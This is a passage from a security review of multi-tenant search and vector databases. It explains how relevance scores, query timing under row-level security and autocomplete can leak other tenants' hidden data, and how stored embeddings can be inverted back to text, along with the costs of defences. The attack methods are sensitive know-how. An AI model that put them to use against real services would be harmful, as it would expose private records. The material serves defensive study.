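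According to Eric, who checked the entry on 12 August, it advises putting the tenant's scope into the index query and having the server verify it, instead of filtering after the search. The entry's predecessor, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, recommends fine-grained access controls, permission-aware vector stores, and strict partitioning of the data inside the database.

Arceo and Narsing's recall figures support the advice to filter during the search. Eric adds that if the filter runs afterwards, the search has already ranked other tenants' documents, and a short list of results or an unusual delay may reveal that they exist. The advice to verify the scope on the server fits the hotel trials, where agents got past the tool by changing a record that the server trusted.

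A programmer could follow the first half of OWASP's advice and still repeat Spring's mistakes by putting the tenant's scope into the index query as unescaped text. Server verification helps only if it covers the value that ends up in the query. The safest value is one the server reads from a signed credential, because the user cannot type it.

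## What search scores and response times reveal about hidden documents

A tenant filter can work correctly on every query and still leak information about hidden documents. With post-filtering, the user receives only permitted documents, but the database processes matches from all tenants before filtering them. A hidden document may therefore change the relevance score of one of the user's own documents or slightly delay an empty reply.

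The faults in Spring AI came from programming mistakes, and an upgrade fixed them. The leaks in this section occur even when the filter is present and correct, because of how the database saves time or ranks results.

### How a stranger's document changes a score

Text search engines rank documents partly by how rare the query's words are. If someone at the building contractor searches for "crane liability", nearly every contract in the store mentions liability, so the engine gives more weight to "crane". The usual measure of rarity is inverse document frequency, or idf. Its textbook formula is

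idf = 1 + log(N / (df + 1))

where N is the number of documents in the index and df is the number that contain the word. For a one-word search, a document's score is the word's idf multiplied by the number of times the word appears in the document.

Suppose an index holds 1,000 documents, and only one, the contractor's, contains the name of a small crane supplier. The name's idf is 1 + ln(1,000/2) = 7.21. If a second document contains the name, the idf falls to 1 + ln(1,000/3) = 6.81. This lowers the score of the contractor's document, though the document hasn't changed, and the drop is the same whether the second document belongs to the contractor or to a rival.

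This drop is the same for a store of any size, because N cancels out and leaves ln(3/2), or about 0.41. It is smaller for more common words. If the number of documents containing a word rises from 100 to 101, its idf falls by only about 0.01. The leak is therefore strongest for rare words, which are also the most likely to point to a particular person, project or supplier.

Many search engines now use BM25, a later formula. It usually measures rarity as ln(1 + (N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5)), which gives 6.50 and then 5.99 in the same example. BM25 also uses the average length of all documents in the index, a second statistic to which every tenant contributes.

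Büttcher and Clarke (2005), in *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments*, described this leak on a single computer shared by several users. Of the five desktop search programs they examined, only Apple's Spotlight let ordinary users search one index of everybody's files and then removed the results they weren't allowed to see. Büttcher and Clarke didn't know Spotlight's ranking formula, so they could only conjecture that it leaked.

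The number of files that mention a word can reveal sensitive information. An industrial spy who knows that a company is developing a chemical process could track how many files mention each likely compound, and eventually work out which ones the process uses without opening a file. Two accounts on the same computer could also use the counts to pass messages that wouldn't appear in the file-access logs.

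The order of the results depends on the same statistics as the scores, so hiding the scores doesn't solve the problem. Büttcher and Clarke showed that a user who sees only the order can estimate how many files contain a word. If the true number is 11,000, their method places it between 10,990 and 11,111.

### GitHub's shared search index

Twelve years later, Wang, Grubbs and colleagues (2017) became the first to demonstrate the leak on a live service, in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*. They began by surveying search software. They set up Elasticsearch, a widely used text search engine, with two invented tenants called Alice and Bob. When Bob added a document containing a word from one of Alice's documents, Alice's score for that word fell. It kept falling as Bob added more such documents, and returned to its original value when he deleted them.

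All of Alice's searches had a tenant filter. Wang and colleagues tried both common ways to restrict an Elasticsearch search to one tenant, including a filter inside the query, and the scores leaked information in both cases. The filter controls which documents come back, but the engine still counts words across all tenants' documents. OWASP's advice to put the tenant's scope into the index query is therefore not enough to prevent leaks through keyword scores.

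They found the same leak in MySQL and in five hosted search services, including two of Amazon's. They write in their introduction that all the systems they surveyed leaked, but their survey lists five that did not, apparently because they kept a separate index for each tenant. Those five include PostgreSQL's text search and Google App Engine.

GitHub ran its search on Elasticsearch at the time and kept private and public repositories in the same indexes, so anyone with a free account shared an index with paying customers. But GitHub had divided the index into shards, and a score depends only on documents in the same shard, so an outsider needed a document on the target's shard, much as an attacker in a public cloud needs a program on the target's machine.

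Wang and colleagues overcame this by placing a document on practically every shard. Over 104 hours, they created 1,026 repositories from one account, which landed on 191 different shards. They stopped after 100 repositories in a row had landed on shards they had already found. If GitHub had had 200 shards, the chance of such a run would have been (191/200)^100, or about 1%, so they had probably found nearly all of them.

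A test document's score fell from 9.04 to 8.84 when a second document contained the same word. Repeated searches for one word usually differed only in the fourth decimal place, though index maintenance sometimes caused larger jumps. To protect real users, Wang and colleagues planted random strings in their own accounts and tried to detect those. Each test used 50 planted strings and 50 absent ones, and they made no errors in 50 tests. They could also estimate how many hidden documents contained a string, with an average error of about two documents for counts of up to 999.

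They then measured how often a hit would be a coincidence. Almost every random string of four or five characters already occurred somewhere on a shard, so a hit on one that short was uninformative. Fewer than 0.5% of strings with nine or more characters occurred there. The leak was therefore useful for guessing values that are long enough to be unusual but have few enough possibilities to try, such as a card number when the attacker already knows most of its digits.

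GitHub's search limits also slowed the guessing. At 5,000 searches an hour, one account could test 120,000 guesses a day on one shard, so testing a million possible values would take more than eight days. Wang and colleagues estimate under a day, which doesn't fit the limit they report. Using more accounts, which were free, would shorten the time.

A hit showed that somebody on the shard had the string but not who, just as a match in a deduplicated storage service shows only that somebody has the file. An attacker could narrow down the owner if the shard also held many documents with words specific to one company.

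Wang and colleagues found the leak in two smaller services as well. Orchestrate.io, a hosted database, had at least 50 shards, which they mapped in 12 hours. Xen.do let people search their email, files and business accounts together, and put data from all these sources into the same shared indexes. Wang and colleagues also tested Büttcher and Clarke's point about hidden scores. GitHub's website showed only the order of results, and the order still leaked information. On Orchestrate.io the order-only method failed, apparently because the service gave words different weights depending on their position in the query.

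### What an empty reply's delay can show

Row-level security causes a different leak in relational databases. If the database applied the tenant rule first, it would often have to read the whole table for each query. PostgreSQL usually avoids this by using an index, here a sorted list of the values in one column, to find the rows that match the user's conditions, then applying the tenant rule only to those rows.

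PostgreSQL allows this shortcut only for operations that its developers have marked "leakproof", such as testing whether two values are equal or which is larger. The restriction is meant to prevent leaks through error messages. Without it, a user could write a query that divides by zero only if a hidden row contains a certain value, and the error would show that the value was there. Leakproof operations produce no such errors, but the rule that runs after them still takes time.

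The total time is roughly the time to search the index plus the time to apply the rule to each match. If no row matches, the second part is zero. If a hidden row matches, the database checks the rule, discards the row and returns an empty result slightly later.

*RLS Side Channels* (Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison, 2023) shows that response times can reveal hidden records in PostgreSQL databases that Amazon manages for its customers. The test database held two million invented patients, and a rule let each doctor see only patients at the doctor's own site. Searches for a nonexistent patient number and for a patient at another site both returned nothing, but the first took 377 microseconds on average and the second took 890.

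They then ran the test every three minutes for 24 hours while other programs put a varying load on the database. With ten queries per patient number, they were right about whether the number existed in 99.77% of cases from the same Amazon zone and 99.63% from a different one. On Microsoft's SQL Server the gap was much smaller, about 386 against 404 microseconds, but still detectable. On PostgreSQL the delay also grew in proportion to the number of matching rows, so it revealed how many hidden patients had a given age.

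Rasin, Herbick and colleagues (2024) were more sceptical in *On Vulnerability of Access Control Restrictions to Timing Attacks*. They used about 149,000 salary records of San Francisco city employees and an account that could see only the health department. Each query covered a salary range with five visible rows and a different number of hidden ones. With a simple access rule, average query times ranged from 16 to 22 milliseconds, and only one of the three comparisons with the baseline was statistically significant. The slowest range was not the one with the most hidden rows.

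With an artificial pause of one millisecond added to each check of the rule, response times rose from 28 to 550 milliseconds as the number of hidden rows went from 2 to 232. The number of hidden rows could then be estimated from the response time alone. The estimate for one range was 86, and the true number was 79. Estimates for small numbers were poor, including minus 6 for a range with no hidden rows.

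The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rasin and colleagues restarted the database before every query to clear its memory, so their times probably included slow and variable reads from disk. Dar and colleagues kept the data in memory, where a search takes well under a thousandth of a second and a small difference is easier to detect. Both found that it matters how much computation the rule needs. In a separate comparison, Dar and colleagues found that a rule comparing the user's name with a label in the row added about 16 millionths of a second, while one that looked the user up in another table added about 130.

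### How much the cost of the rule matters

Espiritu and Cash (2026) measured this difference under controlled conditions in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*. Their hospital database had a million patients and 10,000 doctors, each with a separate clinic. One version of the tenant rule looked up the doctor's clinic in a table, and the other read it from a setting attached to the doctor's session. The researchers connected as one doctor and tried to determine whether certain values appeared in other clinics' patient records while other programs kept the database busy.

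| Load on the database | Measurements of each query | Accuracy, rule with table lookup | Accuracy, rule with session setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 72.7% |
| None | 8 | 100% | 95.6% |
| 50% | 1 | 99.5% | 57.1% |
| 50% | 8 | 99.99% | 71.9% |
| 95% | 1 | 96.4% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 8 | 99.99% | 60.2% |

With the table lookup, four or fewer measurements were enough for about 99.9% accuracy, even on a database at 95% load. With the session setting, one measurement on a busy database was no better than guessing, which would be right about 50% of the time.

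Distance made little difference for the rule with a table lookup. With the attacker in Salt Lake City and the database about 3,000 km away in South Carolina, one measurement of an idle database gave the right answer 99.8% of the time. At 50% load, accuracy fell to 95.5% with one measurement but rose to 99.7% with eight. Encrypting the database's files on disk changed nothing, because the database decrypts the data before it searches.

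The simpler rule is closer to what a service like the contractor's assistant would use, because each employee belongs to one tenant and the database only has to compare two labels. This makes the channel noisier, but an attacker with enough time can keep repeating the measurement. A rule that works out a user's rights from several tables, as a large organization might need, gives a much clearer signal.

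### From a yes-or-no answer to a whole record

Until 2026, researchers had mostly shown how to check a guess. An attacker who suspected that a certain patient number was in the database could confirm it, but one without a guess would have to try every possibility, which for US Social Security numbers means a billion guesses. Dar and colleagues suggested that an attacker could combine small leaks into larger ones and showed that delays could reveal facts about a known patient's age, but they did not recover whole tables.

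Espiritu and Cash showed that the severity of the leak depends on the kinds of query a database accepts. A query for one exact value tests a single guess, but a query for a range can rule out every value in it with one empty result. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so about 30 answers are enough to single out one value among a billion. Queries with several conditions also show whether two values belong to the same row, so an attacker can connect a number to an age and a postcode.

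In the hospital database with the table lookup, Espiritu and Cash recovered 99.99% of the million hidden Social Security numbers in two and a half hours, using 40 million queries. They estimated that trying every number would have taken two billion queries and about 70 hours. They then linked the numbers to postcodes and ages for a sample of 100,000 patients, which took about 1.3 hours and produced no errors.

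Small errors add up over such a long chain of answers. If each answer is right 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that 30 in a row are all right is 0.999^30, or about 97%. That chance falls to 74% at 99% accuracy, and to about 26% at 95.6%, the best result in the table for the simpler rule. Espiritu and Cash ran the full recovery only against the rule with the table lookup, so their near-perfect results come from the easier case for an attacker.

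When the attack ran eight searches in parallel to save time, the extra load disturbed the measurements, and it recovered only about half of the numbers. Forty million queries from one account should also attract attention, although recovering one particular person's record takes far fewer.

For text search, the key improvement over guessing whole words came from autocomplete queries. Espiritu and Cash tested Elasticsearch and its offshoot OpenSearch with document-level security, which applies an access rule to documents as row-level security does to rows. In 2005, Büttcher and Clarke had warned that a search engine that accepts long phrases could let someone rebuild a file word by word. Wang and colleagues considered phrase queries and searches for parts of words in 2017, but did not yet see how these could improve on guessing whole words.

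When a user types the beginning of a word, Elasticsearch looks up the indexed words that start with those characters, including words that occur only in hidden documents, and uses their statistics in the score. An attacker can therefore tell from the score whether any hidden word begins with those characters, and can recover a word one character at a time. An eight-character password made of lowercase letters and digits has 36^8, or about 2.8 trillion, possibilities, but finding it this way takes at most 8 × 36 = 288 tests if no other hidden word matches the prefixes tested.

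Some Elasticsearch indexes also store short sequences of words to speed up autocomplete. In those indexes, the same leak reveals which words follow each other, and an attacker can join overlapping sequences into sentences. Espiritu and Cash tested this on the energy company Enron's emails, which researchers often use as sample text. They recovered every indexed word and every sequence of up to four words without error. Recovery took about 12 seconds for one email and six hours for 1,000. With ten emails, they pieced together long, understandable passages, but they couldn't always tell where one email ended and the next began.

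They describe these conditions as a best case. The index had a single shard, nobody else changed it during the attack, and the attacker could add documents and see exact scores. On a live service, another user's new document can change a word count between two measurements and produce a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues dealt with many of these difficulties on GitHub, but only for whole words.

### Repairs and their costs

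The most direct way to stop word statistics from revealing hidden documents is to count only the documents the user may see. Büttcher and Clarke built a search engine that removes other people's files from its word lists before it calculates anything. On a collection of 528,155 documents, searches by a user who could read everything took 54% longer than with post-filtering when the lists came from disk and 74% longer when they were already in memory. For a user who could read only a small share of the files, as is usual for a tenant in a shared index, their engine was faster than post-filtering because it had fewer documents to score. Wang and colleagues doubted that the approach would suit large cloud services, since every shard would have to store the access rules.

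They proposed taking the word statistics from public data instead. The engine still searches everyone's documents and filters the results, but it weights words by how rare they are in a public collection, so hidden documents don't affect the weights. The extra table would take about 250 megabytes for all of English Wikipedia, which has 14.5 million different words. Search time rose by about 1%.

Wang and colleagues tested search quality with 150 standard queries on a collection of about 530,000 documents, using word statistics from the Enron emails. Average precision, a measure of how well a search ranks relevant documents above irrelevant ones, was 0.17 with both the real statistics and Enron's. The share of relevant documents among the top five results was 43% with both under the older formula, and fell from 44% to 43% under BM25. These results are encouraging, but the tests covered only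 English prose, and the search engine was not very good even with the real statistics. A building contractor's part numbers and product names may not appear in any public collection, and the engine would then treat them all as equally rare.

Even if the weight of each word comes from public data, autocomplete scores can still reveal that hidden words exist, because the engine includes those words when it adds up the weights. Espiritu and Cash recommend including only words that the user may see, or leaving the combined weight out of the score. They think few applications would notice if it were left out, because it is the same for every result in a single autocomplete query.

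For PostgreSQL, they sorted the index by clinic and then by the searched value, and rewrote the tenant rule so that the database could use this order. The database then went straight to the doctor's own clinic and never compared the query with another clinic's rows. The attack's accuracy fell from 100% to between 49% and 53%, which is no better than guessing. When they made only one of the two changes, accuracy stayed at 100%.

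This repair suits the common case in which each row belongs to one tenant. It doesn't work for access rules too complicated to express as a position in an index, and it can add substantial overhead for tables with many searchable columns. It also slows down administrators' searches across all tenants. Dar and colleagues proposed making the database run the rule on a dummy row when it finds no match, so that a search takes equally long whether or not a match exists. This works well for columns whose values are all unique, such as patient numbers. For a column such as age, the database would have to make every search take as long as a search for the most common value, and they recommend not relying on row-level security for such columns.

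Giving each tenant a separate index removes both the timing leak and the scoring leak, as Espiritu and Cash point out, but it means running many indexes.

### Why vendors rate the problem as minor

Database vendors have known about these channels for years and have mostly just documented them as a limitation. PostgreSQL's developers acknowledge in their manual that an attacker might learn something about the amount or distribution of unseen data. Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, notes the scoring leak in its documentation but still writes that document-level security "prevents users from viewing restricted documents". That is literally true, since the attacker never opens a document, but it would mislead most customers if the text can be reconstructed.

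After the 2017 study, Xen.do immediately removed scores from its results, which makes the leak harder to exploit but doesn't close it. GitHub passed the report to Elastic, which suggested a separate index for each tenant but admitted that this could be too expensive for large services. Elastic also suggested turning off scoring or keeping sensitive words out of the fields that affect ranking. Orchestrate.io's owner announced that it would shut the service down. Espiritu and Cash wrote in 2026 that they had seen no evidence that GitHub had patched its system in response.

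They reported their own findings to PostgreSQL, Elastic and OpenSearch on 25 January 2026. All three acknowledged the report by 9 February, and Elastic indicated that it considered the problems low priority. Espiritu works for MongoDB, which competes with these products, but the researchers have published their experiment scripts so others can check the results.

The vendors have a reasonable case for services where customers can reach the database only through an application with a few fixed searches. Such an application may reject ranges and partial words or hide the scores, and it can limit the number of queries. Espiritu and Cash did not test whether their methods work there and leave it to future research. Users of an assistant that returns only a written answer can measure much less than users with a database connection.

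Their case is weak when analysts, business partners or customers can send their own queries to a shared database. Vendors recommend row-level and document-level security for that kind of access, and Espiritu and Cash used it to recover nearly complete records. GitHub's public search interface lay in between, and it leaked enough to confirm guesses across almost the entire service.

These experiments all used text search engines or relational databases, so their accuracy figures do not apply to vector indexes. Cosine similarity depends only on the two embeddings, so another tenant's document can't lower a passage's score the way it can lower a term's idf. Qdrant's warning about its keyword scores suggests that services combining vector and keyword search still need to check where their word statistics come from.

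## Recovering text from stored embeddings

A vector index can also expose documents if someone obtains its embeddings. Vendors and customers often assume that embeddings are safe to share because each one is only a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers, according to *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026). *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes a similar belief, that embeddings keep a text's meaning but discard its wording. Some companies rely on these assumptions when they keep their documents in-house and send only embeddings to a hosted vector database. Embedding inversion tests whether the host, or someone who steals the embeddings from it, could recover the text.

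### Why an embedding keeps the wording

With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each token takes about 15 bits to specify, so a 32-token sentence takes about 480 bits. An embedding of 768 numbers, at 32 bits each, can hold 24,576 bits, about 50 times as many. This capacity doesn't prove that the embedding preserves the wording, but training only pushes the embeddings of similar texts close together, without making them identical. For example, "30 days' notice" and "60 days' notice" still get slightly different embeddings. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) found no sign that different texts end up with the same embedding.

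An inversion model is a language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings to reconstruct a text from its embedding alone. Its first attempt usually gets the subject right but many of the words wrong. Vec2Text, a method by Morris and colleagues, therefore adds a second model that corrects the attempt. The method embeds the attempt, compares the result with the target embedding, revises the text to bring the two closer, and repeats. For a Wikipedia sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass, the first attempt had his name and country right but his birth date and town wrong. The fourth attempt matched every word and comma, and the cosine similarity had risen from 0.85 to 1.00. An attacker who sees a similarity of 1 can be almost certain that the text is correct.

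### The 2023 benchmark

Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages (about two dozen words each) exactly, but under favourable conditions. Both the test passages and the five million training passages came from Wikipedia, and the embeddings came from GTR-base, a public model that the method could query at every step. The method also needed 50 rounds of correction and several candidate texts to reach 92%. With one candidate, it recovered 41%.

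Longer texts were much harder to recover. On an OpenAI model, the method recovered 61% of web passages of up to 32 tokens, but only 8% of passages of up to 128 tokens, which averaged 81 tokens. The longer reconstructions still had most of the right words.

Morris and colleagues got their most worrying result on hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes that contained a name. They recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of the full names, although they had trained the inversion model on Wikipedia. Incorrect results were often close to the original text. For example, the method returned "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson".

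The tests included no text longer than 128 tokens, while embedding models accept thousands. A full page of the contractor's crane contract is far longer than that, but a semantic cache stores embeddings of employees' questions about the contract, which are well within the tested length.

### Inversion with less to start from

Vec2Text needs millions of pairs of texts and embeddings. If the service uses a public embedding model, anyone can make these pairs by embedding their own texts. Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding five million passages at $35 in 2023. The need for these pairs protects a service only if its model is private or unknown, and later research has weakened even that protection.

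*ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) reduced the number of leaked pairs of texts and embeddings to between 1 and 1,000. The researchers trained an inversion model on public text using their own embedding model, then used the leaked pairs to learn how to convert the victim's embeddings into their model's format. They measured recovery with ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 100 how much two texts share words in the same order. With 1,000 pairs, their attack scored 38 to 46, depending on the embedding model, while Vec2Text scored no more than 17 with the same pairs.

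They also call the attack partly successful with a single pair, but this is generous, since it scored about 10 and random numbers in place of embeddings scored 7. Even with 1,000 pairs, the method recovered few names and numbers. It gives a fair idea of what a sentence is about and sometimes recovers nearly the whole sentence.

Two methods from February 2026 improve on earlier ones in different ways. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) needs no leaked pairs or training, but it must be able to query the victim's embedding model. The method in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) needs training but no access to the embedding model afterwards, so the embedding provider would see no unusual requests during the inversion. It was 75% to 81% accurate on three recent embedding models. If that is accuracy per token and errors are independent, even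 at 81% only about 0.1% (0.81^32) of 32-token texts would be recovered without a mistake.

### When the model is unknown

Outsiders may be able to identify a company's embedding model even if the company doesn't disclose it. Raelijohn and colleagues identified the model behind a search service using only the set of documents it returned, without seeing scores, ranks or embeddings. This works only if the documents are public and the model is on the attacker's list of candidates.

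Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, addressed the harder case, in which the attacker has only the embeddings and cannot identify or query the model that made them. Two embedding models give the same sentence completely different numbers, but they arrange sentences in similar ways, with those about cranes near each other and far from recipes. Jha and colleagues trained a translator to align the two arrangements without any text known to be in both sets of embeddings. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) later did the same kind of alignment with simpler, linear transformations.

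The test compared each translated embedding with 8,192 embeddings from the known model, one of which belonged to the same text. For texts like those in training, the matching embedding was the closest in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. For medical records the range was 1% to 100%, and the low results came from pairs of models with different underlying designs.

They then inverted translated embeddings of 50 emails from Enron. For the best pair of models, a language model judged that the reconstructions revealed information about 80% of the emails, which is a much lower standard than exact recovery. For example, an email to John listing trades was reconstructed as a remark about future transactions that "may await John G". An attacker would learn who and what the email was about, but not which trades it listed.

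### What the latest tests recovered

In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes applied Vec2Text to embedding models from OpenAI and Mistral, both commercial, and to GTR-base. They used 800 texts of each of five kinds, all 60 to 80 characters long. From the OpenAI model's embeddings they recovered 47% of health-related prompts exactly, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces, compared with 25% of general prompts, 14% of Wikipedia passages and 10% of code snippets. They recovered 32% of the health prompts from the Mistral model's embeddings and 15% from GTR-base's. They suggest that the health prompts may have been easier to recover because many follow a pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of something.

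Elaasar and Lopes recovered 9% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base embeddings, while Morris and colleagues had recovered 92% of longer passages from the same model. This doesn't mean that embeddings have become safer since 2023, because Elaasar and Lopes used at most five rounds of correction and one candidate text, and trained on web passages instead of Wikipedia. An attacker who wants a particular text can search for longer. However, Elaasar and Lopes ran no test without the embedding, so it's unclear how much of their success came from the language model guessing common phrases.

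The largest amount of text came from a different kind of index, used by some newer systems that search images of document pages. These systems store about a thousand embeddings per page, one for each small square of the image. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, trained an image generator to redraw pages from these embeddings. They needed only the victim's stored index, because they could tell from the embeddings which of 13 public models had produced them.

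The redrawn pages contained 47% of the original words and 45% of the numbers, acronyms and capitalized words. The most similar pages in the training data contained 23% and 15%, because documents of the same kind share vocabulary. When Liu and colleagues used a redrawn page as a search query, its original ranked first among 19,252 pages 98.4% of the time. They recovered 59 of 60 numbers in one statistical table, which they picked as an example.

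The one wrong number shows a limit of the method, since an attacker can't easily tell which figures the generator made up. The results also depended heavily on the embedding model. With a second model, the redrawn pages contained only 8% of the words, fewer than the most similar training page would have contained.

| Study | What the observer holds besides the embeddings | Text | Exact recovery | Partial recovery |
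|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Access to the embedding model and millions of pairs made with it | Wikipedia passages, 32 tokens | 92% | Nearly all words |
| Morris and colleagues | The same | Web passages, up to 128 tokens | 8% | Most words |
| Morris and colleagues | The same | Hospital notes, 32 tokens | 26% | 89% of full names |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 1,000 leaked pairs | Sentences from the web | A few, nearly | ROUGE-L of 38 to 46 |
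| Jha and colleagues | A different embedding model, and many embeddings from the unknown one | Emails | None claimed | Some information about up to 80% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Access to the embedding model and millions of pairs made with it | Prompts, Wikipedia and code, 60 to 80 characters | 6% to 47% | Similar meaning for prose |
| Liu and colleagues | Public pages and the public model that made the index | Images of whole document pages | None claimed | Up to 47% of words |

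### When this matters between tenants

An attacker can invert another tenant's embeddings only after obtaining them, and an ordinary user of a shared assistant never sees any. Chen and colleagues describe three ways an attacker could get them: an API can return them, the attacker can intercept traffic between an AI agent and the database, or an insider or configuration error can expose the database. Liu and colleagues also list backups and snapshots of the index as sources.

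Often the attacker wouldn't need inversion, because a stolen copy or a broken filter usually exposes the passages. Inversion helps when the attacker gets the embeddings without the text, for example if the software firm keeps the contracts on its own servers and rents only the index, or if a faulty search returns embeddings instead of passages.

Text recovery also matters after a customer leaves, because many databases only mark an embedding as deleted and leave it in storage, at least for a time. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) found that text can still be recovered from such embeddings in HNSW indexes, although the reconstructions were poor, with a ROUGE-L of about 21. If the contractor cancelled its contract and the software firm erased the documents, the embeddings could still be on the host's disks.

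A shared index also helps an attacker who doesn't know the embedding model, because it contains more embeddings. The translator built by Jha and colleagues matched the right text 92% of the time when given a million embeddings from the unknown model, 81% with 50,000, and 1% with 10,000. A small tenant's own index might hold too few embeddings for this, but an index shared by several hundred tenants probably holds enough.

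### Are embeddings anonymous?

Stored embeddings aren't anonymous, at least for short texts. A host that could recover 89% of patients' names from embedded notes can't call its data anonymous. Even where the text can't be recovered, someone who already has a document, long or short, can embed it with the same public model and look for the result in the store. Liu and colleagues note that this links a known document to its stored index.

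The published evidence doesn't support the claim that embeddings of long passages reveal almost as much as the text. None of these studies recovered a page of prose word for word from a single embedding. But as Morris and colleagues caution, an attacker who can't recover the exact words may still learn something cruder, such as which area of medicine a note concerns. A competitor of the contractor might need only the supplier's name and the word "dispute".

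Morris and colleagues conclude that embeddings need the same protection as the text they came from, and Liu and colleagues conclude the same about page indexes. This is a sensible default for a shared service. It takes little extra work when the text already has access controls, encryption on disk and a deletion policy, because the firm can apply them to the index too.

### Defences that change the embedding

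A provider could instead alter the embeddings so that they still work for search but no longer give up their text. The simplest way is to add random noise:

φ_noisy(x) = φ(x) + λε

Here φ(x) is the original embedding of text x, ε is a list of random numbers with a typical size of 1, and λ sets the amount of noise. With λ = 0.01 and 768 numbers, the noise moves the embedding by about 0.01 × √768 = 0.28, which is large compared with the embedding's length of 1. Yet it changes the similarity to any one query by only about 0.01, because nearly all of the movement is in directions that don't affect that similarity. An inversion model uses all the directions, so the noise disturbs it far more.

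Morris and colleagues measured both effects, scoring reconstructions with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that two texts share and runs from 0 to 100. At a noise level of λ = 0.01, search quality fell by 2% and the BLEU score fell from 80 to 10. At a tenth of that noise, BLEU was still 72, and at ten times as much, search stopped working. So a narrow range of noise levels seemed to protect the text with little loss in search quality. But they had trained their inversion model only on clean embeddings, and they warned that one trained on noisy embeddings might recover more of the text.

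Attackers who account for the noise recover much more. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who sees only noisy embeddings but knows or can estimate how much noise the provider adds. Training Vec2Text on noisy embeddings didn't help much, because Vec2Text compares the target embedding with the embedding of its own attempt, and when both are noisy, the difference is even noisier. They therefore trained another model to remove most of the noise first. On GTR-base, with texts cut to 32 tokens, this raised BLEU from 19 to 49, compared with 63 on clean embeddings. With twice the noise, it still reached 40.

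Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness. On an OpenAI model, noise at λ = 0.01 reduced their ROUGE-L score only from 38 to 36. Noise at λ = 0.05 reduced it to 21, but the accuracy of a program that used the embeddings to classify sentence pairs also fell from 75% to 50%.

They also tested differential privacy, which calibrates the noise to limit how much a released embedding can reveal about its text. They count it as a failure because the inversion score stayed above a quarter of its original value. But the reported scores of 11 to 13 are about the same as the 12 for random embeddings in the same setting, so the remaining overlap probably comes from ordinary English phrases. At the weakest privacy setting, the classifiers worked almost as well as before. The defense therefore looks better than Chen and colleagues suggest, but they tested classification, and the noise may do more harm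 to search, which has to pick a few passages out of thousands.

*TextCrafter* (2025) replaces random noise with changes computed to make inversion fail while keeping the embedding within a set distance of the original. A fair test would need an attacker who knows how the defense works.

The provider can also transform all embeddings with a secret key. Rotating every embedding and every query in the same way preserves the angles between them, so the search results stay the same. In the tests in *Ghost Vectors*, a secret rotation cut Vec2Text's ROUGE-L score by about two thirds. But the server must keep the key to transform new queries, so a thief who copies the server's settings along with the index can reverse the rotation. The secret scaling factor in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) avoids this weakness because only the user knows it. Encrypted vector search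 goes further and lets the server search embeddings it can't read.

Transforming embeddings does little to prevent text recovery if the transformation doesn't depend on a well-kept secret. Chen and colleagues tried watermarking the embeddings and, separately, shuffling the order of the numbers within each one. Inversion scores on the OpenAI model dropped only from 38 to 32 with watermarking and 34 with shuffling. Their method learns from leaked pairs how to convert one kind of embedding into another, so it can learn to undo much of a fixed transformation at the same time.

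Storing fewer or coarser embeddings also saves space. Liu and colleagues merged the embeddings of similar squares on a page, which cut the number per page to a third or a ninth and lowered search quality by 0.8% or 2.2%. The share of words they recovered fell to about 8%. Storing a page's embeddings in random order, which doesn't affect search in their kind of index, also cut recovery to 8%. But each embedding still contained information about its position on the page, and after they trained a model to restore the order, 94% of redrawn pages could again be matched to their originals.

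| Change to the embeddings | Search quality lost | Recovery by an unprepared attacker | Recovery by a prepared attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, λ = 0.01 | 2% | BLEU 10, from 80 (Morris and colleagues) | BLEU 49, against 63 without noise (Wang, Cui and colleagues) |
| Secret rotation | None | ROUGE-L 7, from 21 (*Ghost Vectors*) | ROUGE-L 22 with the stolen key |
| Page embeddings in random order | None | 8% of words, from 47% (Liu and colleagues) | 23% of words |
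| Page embeddings merged three to one | 0.8% | 8% of words, from 47% (Liu and colleagues) | Not tested |

Merging is the only change in the table that nobody has yet reversed. Liu and colleagues did not try to recover the positions of merged embeddings on the page, and they call the question open. The evidence for merging as a defense is no stronger than the evidence for noise was in 2023, when Morris and colleagues had tested noise only against an attacker who had not prepared for it.

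There is even less evidence that shortening a single text embedding, by keeping fewer of its numbers, makes the text harder to recover. Elaasar and Lopes recovered the most text from the model with the longest embeddings, 1,536 numbers, and the least from the one with 768. But Elaasar and Lopes draw no conclusion about length, because the three models also differ in design and training data and they did not test one model at several lengths.

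## Separate indexes, private retrieval and encrypted vector search

Altering stored embeddings mainly helps after someone has copied them. A provider can also protect a running index by changing how it stores or searches the data. A tenant filter or a separate index keeps other tenants out, but the company hosting the database can still read everything. Encryption mainly protects the data from that host. It doesn't stop another tenant whose query gets past the filter if the service decrypts the results as usual.

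| Protection | What it hides | From whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared index with a tenant filter | Other tenants' documents, but not every sign that they exist | Other tenants | Slower searches |
| Separate index for each tenant | Other tenants' documents and most signs of them | Other tenants | Memory, where tenants share documents, and more indexes to run |
| Random noise on search scores | Whether any one document is in the index | People who may search that index | Worse search results |
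| Encrypted embeddings | The contents of embeddings and queries | The host | Slower searches |
| Oblivious search | Which records a search touches | The host | Extra storage and computing |

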